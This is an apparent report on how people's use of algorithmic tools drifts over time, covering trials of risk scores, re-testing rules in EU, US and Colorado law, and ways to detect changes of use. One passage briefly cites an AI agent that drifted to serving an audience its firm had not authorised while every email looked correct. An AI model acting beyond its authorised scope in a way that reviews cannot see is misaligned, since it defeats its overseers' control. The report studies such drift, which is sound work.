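In a *randomised rollout*, chance determines where staff can see the tool's output. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes trials that randomise single decisions, decision-makers or groups of decision-makers. Randomising decisions gives the most comparisons, but a caseworker who sees scores for some cases may judge later cases differently even when no scores are shown. Randomising whole offices avoids this problem but requires many offices.

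In a *staggered introduction*, every office eventually gets the tool, but some start months later and serve as a comparison until then. This suits an agency that has already decided to buy the tool. It works best if the starting order is random, since an office that volunteers to go first may already be improving. A before-and-after comparison is weaker because other things change too, as in the Somalia figures.

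The remaining design compares cases *near a cut-off*. If a school gives extra help to pupils with a risk score above 70, pupils who score 69 and 71 are probably much alike, and a difference in their later results is probably due to the help. The comparison does not show how the help affects pupils who score 20 or 95. An employer could do something similar by choosing at random among the applicants ranked 41st to 60th, whose scores hardly differ, and following up those it hires.

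*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial at an American child protection agency, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of social workers had minutes to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random set of families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would enter foster care within two years. They consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions.

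Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the agency investigated the same share of families as before. This is good evidence because hospitals record injuries whether or not a social worker has visited, so the trial largely avoids the problem of selective labels. Differences in harm between racial and income groups also appeared to narrow, but those estimates were too uncertain to rely on.

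The workers did not respond to the scores by investigating more high-scoring children. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score led teams to pay more attention to recent changes in a family. Grimon and Mills think the workers may have been judging where a visit would do most good, which the algorithm did not predict. Their estimates suggest that compulsory investigations above a certain score would have done worse than the workers' own decisions. They could not test this directly, because letting the algorithm decide alone was legally and practically impossible.

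In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) studied 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, and later reports of maltreatment fell. This is encouraging, but foster care may reduce reports simply by taking a child out of the home, and fewer reports don't show how the child fared in foster care.

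A trial can also show that a tool has very little effect. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court calculated a pretrial risk score in every case over 30 months but showed it to the judge only in randomly selected cases. Liu and colleagues report that seeing the score had a negligible effect on decisions overall. Grimon and Mills point out that the study evaluated only one judge, so other judges might respond differently.

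These trials tested what happens when people see a score, so they don't support replacing those people with an automatic rule. An insurer could run the same kind of trial by showing length-of-stay forecasts to a random half of its care coordinators. The insurer would have to count falls, returns to hospital and lost mobility after patients leave, because the number of days saved would look just as good if the forecasts were leading coordinators to send people home too soon.

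## Who must re-test a system when its use changes?

Few laws require trials like the one in Northampton County. Several require a new assessment when a system's purpose changes, but most of these were written for cases where a developer alters a product. They work less well when a deployer uses the same product's output in a new way.

### Changing the purpose under the EU AI Act

Most duties in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to *high-risk* systems. These include the tools for hiring, credit, policing and some kinds of insurance listed in Annex III. Before selling such a system, the developer (the "provider" in the Act) must manage its risks, test and document it, and complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. Developers of hiring tools do this check themselves, so even a compulsory re-test may not involve an outsider.

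Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the one given in the developer's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A *substantial modification* requires a new conformity assessment. This is a change after release that the developer did not plan for in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the intended purpose.

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer takes on the developer's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a lower-risk system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that used a general-purpose chatbot to score job applicants could become responsible for the conformity assessment, even though it did not build the model. The original developer must then provide information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not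 be turned into a high-risk one. A developer can therefore avoid that duty by including this restriction in its terms, and the deployer may have to assess a system without access to its inner workings.

None of this binds employers yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The amendments came into force on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to Annex III systems and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

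Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect generally come under them only if their design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. A ranking tool sold to private employers in 2026 could therefore stay outside the rules for years, even if recruiters start relying on it more heavily, as long as its design stays largely the same.

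### The exemption for preparatory work

A system in an Annex III area can still escape the high-risk category under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a human has already completed.
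- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a human properly reviews it.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The exemption does not cover systems that perform *profiling*, which are always high-risk. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, behaviour or performance at work.

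A developer that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and make an entry in a public database, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on May 19, give practical examples but are not binding. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

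### A CV sorter that becomes a ranking tool

Suppose a company sells software that helps recruiters handle CVs, and that the high-risk rules already apply. The software changes in three stages.

| Stage | What happens | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The software copies job titles, dates and qualifications into a table, in alphabetical order of surname | Exempt, as a procedural or preparatory task |
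| 2 | The developer adds a column that estimates each applicant's "fit" from 0 to 100 | High-risk, because the score profiles applicants |
| 3 | Recruiters sort by fit and open only the top 50 CVs | Still high-risk |

The legal status changes at stage 2, when the developer ships the update, but applicants' chances may not change until stage 3, when the recruiters stop reading most of the CVs. The profiling exception works well in this version because it applies before anyone misses out on a job over the score, and because the developer will almost certainly notice that it has added a score.

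Now suppose the developer never adds the score. The original table includes a column for years of experience, and the recruiters start sorting by it and reading only the top 50. The software still only describes CVs, but it now helps determine who gets rejected.

The employer could argue that it hasn't changed the intended purpose, because the developer's documents specify that purpose and nobody has changed them. It could add that the recruiters chose the sorting rule and that sorting a column isn't AI. An applicant could reply that Annex III expressly covers systems intended to filter job applications, and that Article 25 applies to a change of purpose even if the code stays the same. The applicant probably has the better argument if the employer adopted the practice as a policy. If the practice is only a habit, it would be hard to prove when the purpose changed, or that the employer changed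 it at all.

The recruiters' manager is best placed to notice the change, by comparing the number of applications received with the number opened. The developer may not see it unless it collects usage data. The Act requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems and developers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" of them, but these duties apply only to systems that are already high-risk. While everyone treats the CV sorter as exempt, nobody has a specific duty under the Act to look for the change that would end the exemption.

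### Detection, triage and diagnosis in medical devices

American medical-device law has dealt with changes of use for much longer. Most moderate-risk devices reach the market through a *510(k)* submission, in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The manufacturer must file a new submission if it makes a major change to the device's intended use or a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness.

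For software that reads medical scans, FDA regulations separate roles that could all use the same underlying model:

- **Triage** software alerts a clinician that a scan may be urgent. By definition it doesn't mark a location on the image or remove any scan from the queue, and the normal reading still takes place.
- **Detection** software marks places on a scan that a reader might otherwise miss.
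- **Diagnostic** software helps to characterise what is there, for example by estimating how likely a lesion is to be cancer.

A manufacturer of triage software has to show how accurate the software is on its own and that it effectively gets urgent scans to a clinician. For software that both detects and diagnoses, the manufacturer has to test whether readers do better with its help. A company that wanted to sell its triage tool for diagnosis would therefore need new evidence and a new review, even if the model had not changed.

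Manufacturers can get some changes approved in advance. Since December 2022, US law has allowed a *predetermined change control plan*, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, updates that follow it need no new submission. Under FDA guidance, those updates should keep the device within its intended use. A plan might therefore cover retraining a triage tool for a new brand of scanner, but not turning it into a diagnostic tool. Under the AI Act, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release can similarly plan some changes in the initial assessment.

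This system depends on what the manufacturer intends, so it leaves a gap when doctors change how they use a device. Congress has expressly preserved doctors' freedom to use a legally marketed device for any condition, including unapproved (*off-label*) uses. Under FDA regulations, a manufacturer isn't treated as intending an unapproved use solely because it knows that doctors use its device that way. If radiologists began to treat the absence of a triage alert as a sign that a scan was clear, neither they nor the manufacturer would automatically need a new review.

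The FDA has seen signs of this problem. In an April 2022 letter, it warned healthcare providers that some of them might not know the intended use of software that flags suspected blockages in large arteries of the brain. It also reminded them that an alert, or the lack of one, is no substitute for reading the scan. The letter did not require anyone to re-test the software in its new role.

There are good reasons to allow off-label use. A doctor may know that a device will help a particular patient long before a manufacturer has paid for a study, and the doctor is still liable for malpractice. These reasons are weaker for recruiters and police officers, who have no comparable professional duty to the people they judge.

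### Why purpose limitation doesn't solve the problem

The principle of *purpose limitation* in Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) seems well suited to scope drift. An organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and must not later use the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. To judge compatibility, it considers the link between the old and new purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the consequences for people, and any safeguards.

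The principle would help with the railway station's cameras. A company that recorded passengers to measure crowding could not reuse the footage to look for thieves unless the new purpose was compatible or it had some other legal ground, such as consent or a specific law. But the principle would do little about the CV sorter. The employer collected the CVs to choose whom to hire, and both filling in a table and rejecting the applicant ranked 51st serve that purpose. The purpose of the data therefore stays the same when the sorter goes from helping a recruiter read CVs to determining which ones the recruiter sees.

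Other parts of the GDPR come closer. People have a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this right to SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. So the legal status of a description can depend on how heavily someone else relies on it.

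Organisations must also assess the impact of high-risk data processing before they start it, and review that assessment when the risk changes. A recruiter's new habit could count as such a change. But the review covers risks to people's rights, and an employer could complete it without re-testing the tool.

### When AI becomes a "principal basis" for a federal decision

The main American rule for federal agencies is memorandum M-25-21, which OMB, the White House budget office, issued in April 2025. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on matters such as rights, safety or access to employment. An agency must test such a system before deployment and assess its impact, and someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review that assessment. The agency must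 also monitor the system in use and offer people a human review or appeal where appropriate. Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices, and must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply.

Much of OMB's *Memo 25-21* (2025, archived by AGORA) applies to scope drift. It counts a change in the context, scope or intended purpose of an agency's AI use as a "significant modification". Impact assessments must provide for reassessment after such modifications, and monitoring must be designed to detect changes in the context of use. The memo also lists uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact when they are a principal basis for action, including identifying criminal suspects, tracking vehicles over time in public, controlling health-insurance costs and screening people for federal jobs.

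The rule's reach depends on what counts as a principal basis. In August 2026, the director of the Office of Personnel Management gave the office's view in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026). Kupor advised agencies to look at what actually justifies a decision, regardless of who formally approves it. If an official independently reviews the applicant's documents and bases the decision on them, the AI output is generally not a principal basis. If officials "in practice ratify AI outputs" without that review, the output is a principal basis, and the agency must apply the high-impact requirements.

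Of these rules, this one comes closest to describing a change in human behaviour. A federal recruiter who read only the top 50 CVs would have reviewed no documents for the other 950 applicants, so their rejections would seem to rest on the ranking. Kupor also treats hiring statistics as a separate use that needs its own assessment if an agency later uses them in a decision about an individual. An agency that adopts the memo's optional model wording commits to revisiting its classification if the workflow changes or an audit shows that human review isn't working as documented.

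The weakness is that agencies classify their own systems. In *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, observed that agencies have often concluded that a tool isn't high-impact if it doesn't make the decision directly. They can then skip the testing and monitoring that might have revealed how much the tool influences the decision. Anex-Ries was especially concerned that tools that assess and recommend candidates could escape these safeguards.

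Agencies can also waive the requirements. Under M-25-21, an agency's chief AI officer must justify each waiver in writing, renew it every year and report it to OMB. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes a broader waiver power at the Department of Homeland Security. A directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses. These waivers must still be consistent with government-wide policy, so M-25-21's waiver conditions should still apply to the practices that M-25-21 requires.

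Federal policy also encourages repurposing. M-25-21 directs agencies to share models and code, and to reuse existing "assessments of AI performance". That saves money when two agencies have the same task. But Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Wilkinson that a model reviewed for one mission will be reused for another, where the privacy and civil-rights analysis might be entirely different.

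The memorandum binds only federal agencies and does not cover their national security systems. It would not have applied to the police who arrested Robert Dillon, or to a private employer.

### Colorado's "materially influence" test

Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, does cover private employers. It replaces a broader AI law that the state passed in 2024 but never put into effect. The new law applies to technology that "materially influences" important decisions about people in areas such as employment, housing, lending and public benefits. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people or by narrowing the options. Policing isn't one of the covered areas, and insurers largely follow separate rules.

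The law exempts a tool that someone uses "solely" to summarise, organise or present information for human review. The first version of the CV sorter would probably qualify. It would probably lose the exemption once recruiters used its experience column to decide whose applications to read, even without an update, because the exemption depends on how people actually use the tool.

But the change doesn't trigger a re-test. The employer has to tell applicants that it uses the technology and keep records for three years. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must explain what part the tool played. The applicant can then ask for a human review, which the employer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must consider the primary evidence and not simply default to the tool's output. This would help the applicant ranked 51st, who could get somebody to read the CV, but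 the employer would still not have to find out whether years of experience predict good work.

Developers must describe the intended uses, known limitations and inappropriate uses of a tool they sell for such decisions. But they are not liable under the law's discrimination provisions when a deployer uses the tool in a way they did not intend, advertise, configure or contract for. This is fair to a developer whose customer ignores clear instructions, but it also gives developers a reason to describe their products narrowly and not ask how customers use them.

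The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit Elon Musk's xAI had filed against the earlier law could delay the new one. Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) described enforcement as suspended because of the suit. On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave January 1 as the deadline.

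The attorney general's detailed rules were still in draft in October. The US Chamber of Commerce wants to narrow the draft's presumption about when an output materially influences a decision. The attorney general has said he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects that this statement neither defines those violations nor binds future enforcement. The focus on intentional violations also makes action against scope drift unlikely, because such drift is rarely intentional.

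California's rules, which start on the same day, apply more narrowly, to businesses that use an output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan explains that human involvement requires someone to understand the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A recruiter who really considers the ranking alongside each CV would take the tool outside California's rules, but not necessarily outside Colorado's.

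### Comparing the rules

| Rules | What triggers review or new duties | Who is responsible | Is a change in behaviour alone enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A new intended purpose or a substantial modification | The developer, or a deployer that changes the purpose | Arguably, if it makes an exempt system high-risk |
| US medical-device law | A major change in intended use, or a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | The manufacturer | Usually not |
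| GDPR purpose limitation | A new purpose for personal data | The organisation that controls the data | Only if the data serve a new purpose |
| US federal memorandum | AI becomes a principal basis for a decision, or its context or purpose changes significantly | The agency | Yes |
| Colorado law | An output materially influences a covered decision | Mainly the deployer | Yes, but no re-test follows |

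Rules based on a system's stated purpose are easier to enforce, because an inspector can read the manual, and they make developers' duties clear. They work best when a developer adds a feature or advertises a new use. Rules based on actual use can also cover a deployer whose staff have come to rely on an existing output, but applying them requires knowing how the staff use the system.

Usually only the deployer knows that a system's use has changed, and it has little reason to report the change. An employer that admitted its recruiters were using a CV sorter to reject people could take on the developer's full duties in Europe, or have to notify every rejected applicant in Colorado. If the employer said nothing, the manual would still describe the sorter as a tool that fills in a table.

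## How could a change of use be detected?

An employer might not know that its recruiters had begun using a CV sorter to reject people. Ordinary technical checks would probably show the software working well, so somebody would have to look at what the recruiters did after seeing the table.

### Why accuracy checks miss it

Most technical monitoring tracks changes in a system's inputs or in how often its outputs are right. Suppose a police force runs 1,000 face searches every quarter on photographs of similar quality, and the right person is the top match equally often each quarter. Both measures would stay flat even if detectives who used to treat a match as a lead began treating it as grounds for an arrest.

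Checking outputs one at a time has the same weakness. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent that emailed people about investment returns. Every email had the right figures and a suitable closing, so a compliance officer reading them would have found nothing wrong. But the agent was no longer serving the audience that the firm had authorised, and the only trace of this was in the sequence of queries it had run. Requiring human approval of each email would therefore not have helped.

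*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, sorts monitoring into six kinds. One kind checks whether a system still works as intended, but a system can pass that check while people use it for something else. Changes in use belong mostly under another kind, "human factors", which may be relatively underexplored. One workshop participant asked how to document "interpretive drift", changes in people's behaviour that come from using a system.

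### Signals and the records behind them

The best evidence of a change of use is usually in the deployer's files. Detecting each signal in the table requires a particular record, and some of those records must exist before the change.

| Signal | Record needed | Change that deserves a closer look |
|---|---|---|
| Action rate | Each output, linked to what staff did next | Arrests follow a larger share of matches |
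| Override rate | The reviewer's decision on every output, including agreements | Reviewers reject fewer outputs from the same tool |
| Time per case | When the reviewer opened and closed each file | Minutes become seconds |
| Actions with no independent evidence | The case file, with a date on each piece of evidence | More arrests or denials depend on the output alone |
| New users or connected systems | Access logs and a list of data connections | An outside agency starts running searches |
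| Threshold | A dated log of settings and who changed them | Someone lowers it |
| Wording | Warrant applications, denial letters and rejection emails | "Possible match" becomes "identified" |

The action rate is often the hardest to calculate. For example, face search software may log the search while a separate police system logs the arrest, with no shared case number. Dates matter because phone records that arrive after an arrest can't have justified it.

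A drop in staffing can be an early sign that reviewers will have less time for each case. In October 2026, an IT official at the US Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). If an office loses half its reviewers and the number of cases stays the same, the remaining reviewers have half as much time for each case, whatever the policy on human review requires.

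A clerk can easily check wording by searching a year's warrant applications for "match" or "identified by". The application for Robert Dillon's arrest, for example, contained the phrase "93% match". But a new template can change the wording in every file at once without changing what anyone does, so somebody should also read some of the files.

A change of threshold is easy to log, but the public may not hear of it for a long time. British police use facial recognition software to search a national database of more than 19 million custody photographs. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced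 the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the next month.

The journalists used the council's documents to reveal this more than a year later, and officials refused to tell them the current threshold. Changing one setting had made a search four times as likely to give police a name, although the software's purpose had stayed the same. Some forces do explain their settings for live face recognition, which scans passers-by. South Wales Police uses a threshold of 0.64 and requires a "full rationale" to lower it, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*.

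### Testing a rise in uncorroborated arrests

Suppose a police force makes 200 arrests after face matches in one quarter, and reviewers find no evidence besides the match in 10 of the files. In the next quarter, they find no other evidence in 30 of 200 files. The share has risen from 5% to 15%, and a *two-proportion test* shows whether chance could easily explain the difference.

If nothing had really changed, the best estimate of the underlying share would come from both quarters together: 40 of 400, or 10%. The test divides the observed difference by the typical size of a chance difference, called the standard error:

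*z* = (0.15 − 0.05) / √(0.10 × 0.90 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 0.10 / 0.03 ≈ 3.3

Chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, less than once in 1,000 such comparisons. The data are compatible with a real rise of about 4 to 16 percentage points.

The test can't show why the share rose. The force may have taken on more shoplifting cases, which rarely produce phone records or DNA, or a new computer system may have stopped storing laboratory reports with the arrest file. The second quarter's reviewers may also have been stricter about what counts as independent evidence. The force can guard against this last problem by mixing the files from both quarters and hiding the dates.

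The calculation also treats the arrests as separate events. If one detective made 20 of the 30 uncorroborated arrests in a single operation, the evidence for a wider change is much weaker, and the problem may lie with that detective. The test does not show how many of the people arrested were innocent. All 30 might be guilty, and some of the other 170 might be innocent lookalikes whom a witness picked from a photo array.

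A force that tests many signals will get false alarms. With the usual cut-off, *z* above 1.96, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the seven signals in the table are unrelated and a force tests each one every quarter for a year, it has about a 76% chance of at least one false alarm. Raising the cut-off to 3.3 lowers that chance to about 3%, and the example would still be just above the cut-off.

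Slow change is harder to detect. If the share rises by one percentage point a quarter, from 10 files to 12 and then 14, no comparison between neighbouring quarters comes close to the usual cut-off. Koops's definition of function creep describes this kind of change. Comparing every quarter with the first works better, and would typically reach the cut-off in the sixth quarter after the baseline, when the share is 11%. A small force may never have enough cases for a test. A rise from 1 in 20 to 3 in 20 is the same change in percentage terms, but *z* is only about 1.1, so a supervisor would do better to read all 20 files.

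### Operating limits in automated driving

Engineers who build automated vehicles specify the conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself, known as its *operational design domain*. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) uses the example of automated trucks that travel between freight hubs. Each truck has to measure the conditions correctly, compare them with the permitted ones and recognise when it has left its limits. It must then enter a state of minimal risk, for instance by stopping safely.

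If the truck doesn't detect that it has left its limits, it keeps driving. If a fault then occurs, whether it can stop safely may depend on luck, according to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026). Sharp limits can also cause trouble. A vehicle allowed to operate only when humidity is below 90% could cross that limit repeatedly on a day when humidity is about 90%.

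Regulators are making such limits compulsory. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes draft United Nations rules that require manufacturers to define a system's operating conditions, monitor vehicles in service and report safety problems to the authorities. UN News (2026) reported in June that the vehicles must also record safety-relevant data for oversight.

There seems to be no published case of such an alarm detecting a change of purpose. Sensors can measure rain and speed, but no alarm would sound if a company tested a truck for freight and then used it to carry passengers on the same road in the same weather. Limits are also hard to write for machine learning because, as *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out, engineers often use it when they can't fully specify the conditions in advance.

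A police force could still borrow the idea by listing who may run a face search and for which offences, and having the software block any other search. The software could check an officer's unit and the offence code, but not whether the officer would go on to look for other evidence.

### Comparing government inventories

US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, so anyone can compare one year's entry with the next. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, compared the inventories from 2023 to 2025, when the combined inventory grew from 710 entries to 3,611. Entries have no permanent ID numbers, so they matched them by title, description and office, and checked likely pairs by hand. They linked 1,332 uses in the 2024 inventory to entries in the 2025 one.

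In 2024, agencies classified 272 of those uses as affecting people's rights or safety. By 2025 they had moved 44 of the 272, about one in six, out of the equivalent top category, and no longer had to answer questions about impact assessments, monitoring and appeals for them. Such a move could mean that staff had stopped relying on the output, but agencies moved 28 of the 44 straight to "not high-impact" and gave no reason for 18 of those.

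One entry that changed was for Hurricane Score, a tool that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used to rate, from one to five, the risk that someone awaiting an immigration decision outside detention would abscond. In 2024 ICE listed false positives and bias as risks and described a way to contest an outcome. In 2025 it listed only false positives, called the score "one of many factors", and stated that the law precluded an appeal. It also removed country of origin from the list of demographic features. ICE explained none of these changes, so a reader can't tell whether officers had begun to use the score differently or ICE had only reworded the entry.

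Das and colleagues give four reasons an answer about safeguards might disappear from an inventory: the government dropped the question, the agency reclassified the use, the agency left the answer blank, or the use itself changed. The latest inventory would look the same in all four cases, so comparing inventories has revealed changes in what agencies report, but not yet a clear change in how staff act on a tool's output.

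Inventories can also be late. In a July 2026 update to its inventory, the Department of Homeland Security disclosed that ICE had been using a translation tool since June 2025, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. The department's January inventory had listed the tool, which ICE uses in immigration interviews, as not yet deployed. The July update also moved an ICE number-plate tool from operational use back to a pilot and deleted the answers about its safeguards, without explanation. It listed Hurricane Score, which ICE had used since 2019, as retired.

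Counting entries reveals even less. The Justice Department's *AI Inventory* listed 241 uses in 2024, a 1,507% increase in a year, but the department had also widened its reporting under new guidance. Agencies choose what to report, and *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) cites audits that found substantial underreporting.

An auditor can still use an entry to decide where to look. FedScoop reported in January 2026 that Homeland Security had listed a Palantir tool that helps officers extract information from criminal records and warrants. Extracting information is a perception task, but the tool's name, "Enhanced Lead Identification & Targeting for Enforcement", is a reason to check whether it also helps officers choose targets.

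### Incident databases

Incident databases collect reports of harm involving AI, and most depend heavily on the press. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 896* groups eight wrongful arrests that followed face matches into a single record, and its only report is a Washington Post article. The database dates the incident to January 13, 2025, the day the article appeared, although one of the misidentifications, Christopher Gatlin's, dates from 2020. A yearly count of incidents would therefore show one event in 2025 instead of several arrests over the preceding years.

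The database's software also classified the incident under "lack of capability or robustness", a category for technical failures, although the description is about officers who skipped ordinary investigation. A researcher searching for changes of use could easily miss the incident. The record helps people find the reporting, but the journalists had found the change by reading police files. Such changes could appear in databases earlier if deployers reported cases themselves, but participants in the NIST workshops complained that deployers have little incentive to do so.

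### What the Flock search logs revealed

The clearest cases of detection come from outsiders who obtained a deployer's logs. Flock Safety's number-plate system requires officers to type a reason for each search. In May 2025, 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reported on logs that researchers had obtained from the police in Danville, Illinois. The logs contained more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had made for federal authorities or with a possible immigration focus. ICE had no contract with Flock, and many towns had bought the cameras to solve crimes such as carjackings.

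Illinois bans the use of plate-reader data to investigate immigration status. When the Illinois secretary of state's office audited a sample of 12 police agencies, it discovered that Flock Safety, a plate-reader company, was running a pilot with US Customs and Border Protection. Flock's leadership had not known about the pilot, according to the office's statement in *State says Flock Safety broke the law* (2025). Flock paused its federal pilots nationwide. The company says it also cut off 47 agencies' access to Illinois data after an internal audit found that they had repeatedly run searches for reasons the state forbids.

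*Leaving the Door Wide Open* (UW Center for Human Rights, 2025) used similar logs in Washington state. It found that Border Patrol had searched at least ten police departments' data without their explicit authorisation, and that a Texas sheriff's office had run a search that listed the reason as "had an abortion, search for female".

These audits caught changes in who used the system and why. They were possible because Flock recorded the user, agency, date and reason for each search, and public-records laws let outsiders obtain the logs. But the logs don't include search results or what officers did next, so they can't show whether a plate sighting led to a stop. To find that out, an auditor has to read case files, as Chicago's inspector general did with stop reports that cited gunshot alerts.

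### How AI developers analyse usage

Developers of general-purpose models can look for changes of use in the requests that customers send. Anthropic's tool Clio, for example, lets analysts study aggregated patterns in how people use the company's models while protecting individual users' privacy. If an employer first asked a model to summarise CVs and later asked it which applicants to reject, this kind of analysis could in principle detect the shift.

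Such analysis would detect nothing if the employer kept asking for summaries and recruiters began rejecting people based on them. Rao and colleagues cite Clio's developers, who acknowledge that the tool can't definitively determine what a user intends and that privacy trades off against detail. When another company builds a product on the model, the model's developer may know even less about the final decision. There seems to be no public example of such analysis detecting that an organisation had moved from describing people to making decisions about them. It is better suited to finding broad trends that somebody can then investigate with the deployer's records.

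### Compliance data and evaluation evidence

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that data collected for monitoring or compliance should not count as evidence of performance until someone has checked that they support the particular claim. By that standard, a deployer would need such a check before presenting these records as proof that its system works.

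Automated driving is one example. Companies testing vehicles in California had to report *disengagements*, roughly the times when automated driving stopped and a human took over. People have used the reports to compare companies, although the state did not design them for that. One company may test on quiet roads and another in city traffic, and a careful test driver may take over more often. Federal crash reports give the number of crashes but not the number of miles driven.

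The same problem would arise with face searches. If one police force reports two wrongful arrests from 1,000 searches and another reports six from 5,000, the first has fewer reported wrongful arrests but a higher rate (0.2% versus 0.12%). Even those rates could mislead if the second force investigates complaints less thoroughly.

Lin and colleagues propose an *evaluation contract*, a written statement of how the data support the claim. It would state what the evaluator wants to measure, how many opportunities there were for the event to happen, and which people and conditions the claim covers. It would also state how staff recorded events, who controlled the data, and who chose the comparison. Under such a contract, an insurer could truthfully report that physicians signed every denial, but could not present this as evidence that they had examined every patient's case.

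The deployer usually has the best data but also has an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues don't want to exclude it from the evaluation, because an outsider without its records may be unable to evaluate anything. They recommend disclosing the methods, giving outsiders controlled access to data and having independent researchers repeat the analysis. The proposal is conceptual, and nobody has yet shown how well it works. Its most practical advice is to decide before deployment which records an evaluation will need, since a deployer that never recorded how long reviewers spent on each case can't reconstruct those times later.

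### Why the signals can mislead

A low override rate can mean that the software is rarely wrong or that reviewers miss most of its errors. Suppose reviewers at two insurers each reject 2% of the software's recommendations. At the first insurer, 2% of the recommendations are wrong and the reviewers catch them all. At the second, 20% are wrong and the reviewers catch one in ten. An independent check of 100 accepted recommendations would find no errors at the first insurer and about 18 at the second, so a monitoring plan has to include cases where the reviewer agreed with the software.

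Sometimes the records don't exist. Graham (2026), in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, reports that new guidance leaves US agencies to work out which AI-related materials they should preserve, so an auditor may find a decision without the output that prompted it. Other records exist but are secret. The Justice Department withheld some information from its 2025 inventory, according to FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*, and the military's records of which strikes used Maven are classified.

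Staff may also adapt to a measure. Participants in the NIST workshops cited *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people are under pressure to meet it. Flock's "reason" field exposed immigration searches because officers typed "immigration", but an officer who knows that journalists read the logs can type "investigation". The Washington logs already contain many such vague entries. If a police force counts uncorroborated arrests, its detectives might add a photo lineup to every file, which would improve the figures without adding much independent evidence.

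Deployers can also benefit from not checking how a tool is used. When the University of Washington researchers asked the city of Sedro-Woolley for its Flock audit reports, the city replied that it had not run any, "therefore no records exist". Five other cities refused to release reports of outside searches, arguing that their agencies had never reviewed the reports and that the reports were not public records. If that argument succeeds, a police department can keep such reports from the public by not reviewing them.

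### A minimal monitoring plan

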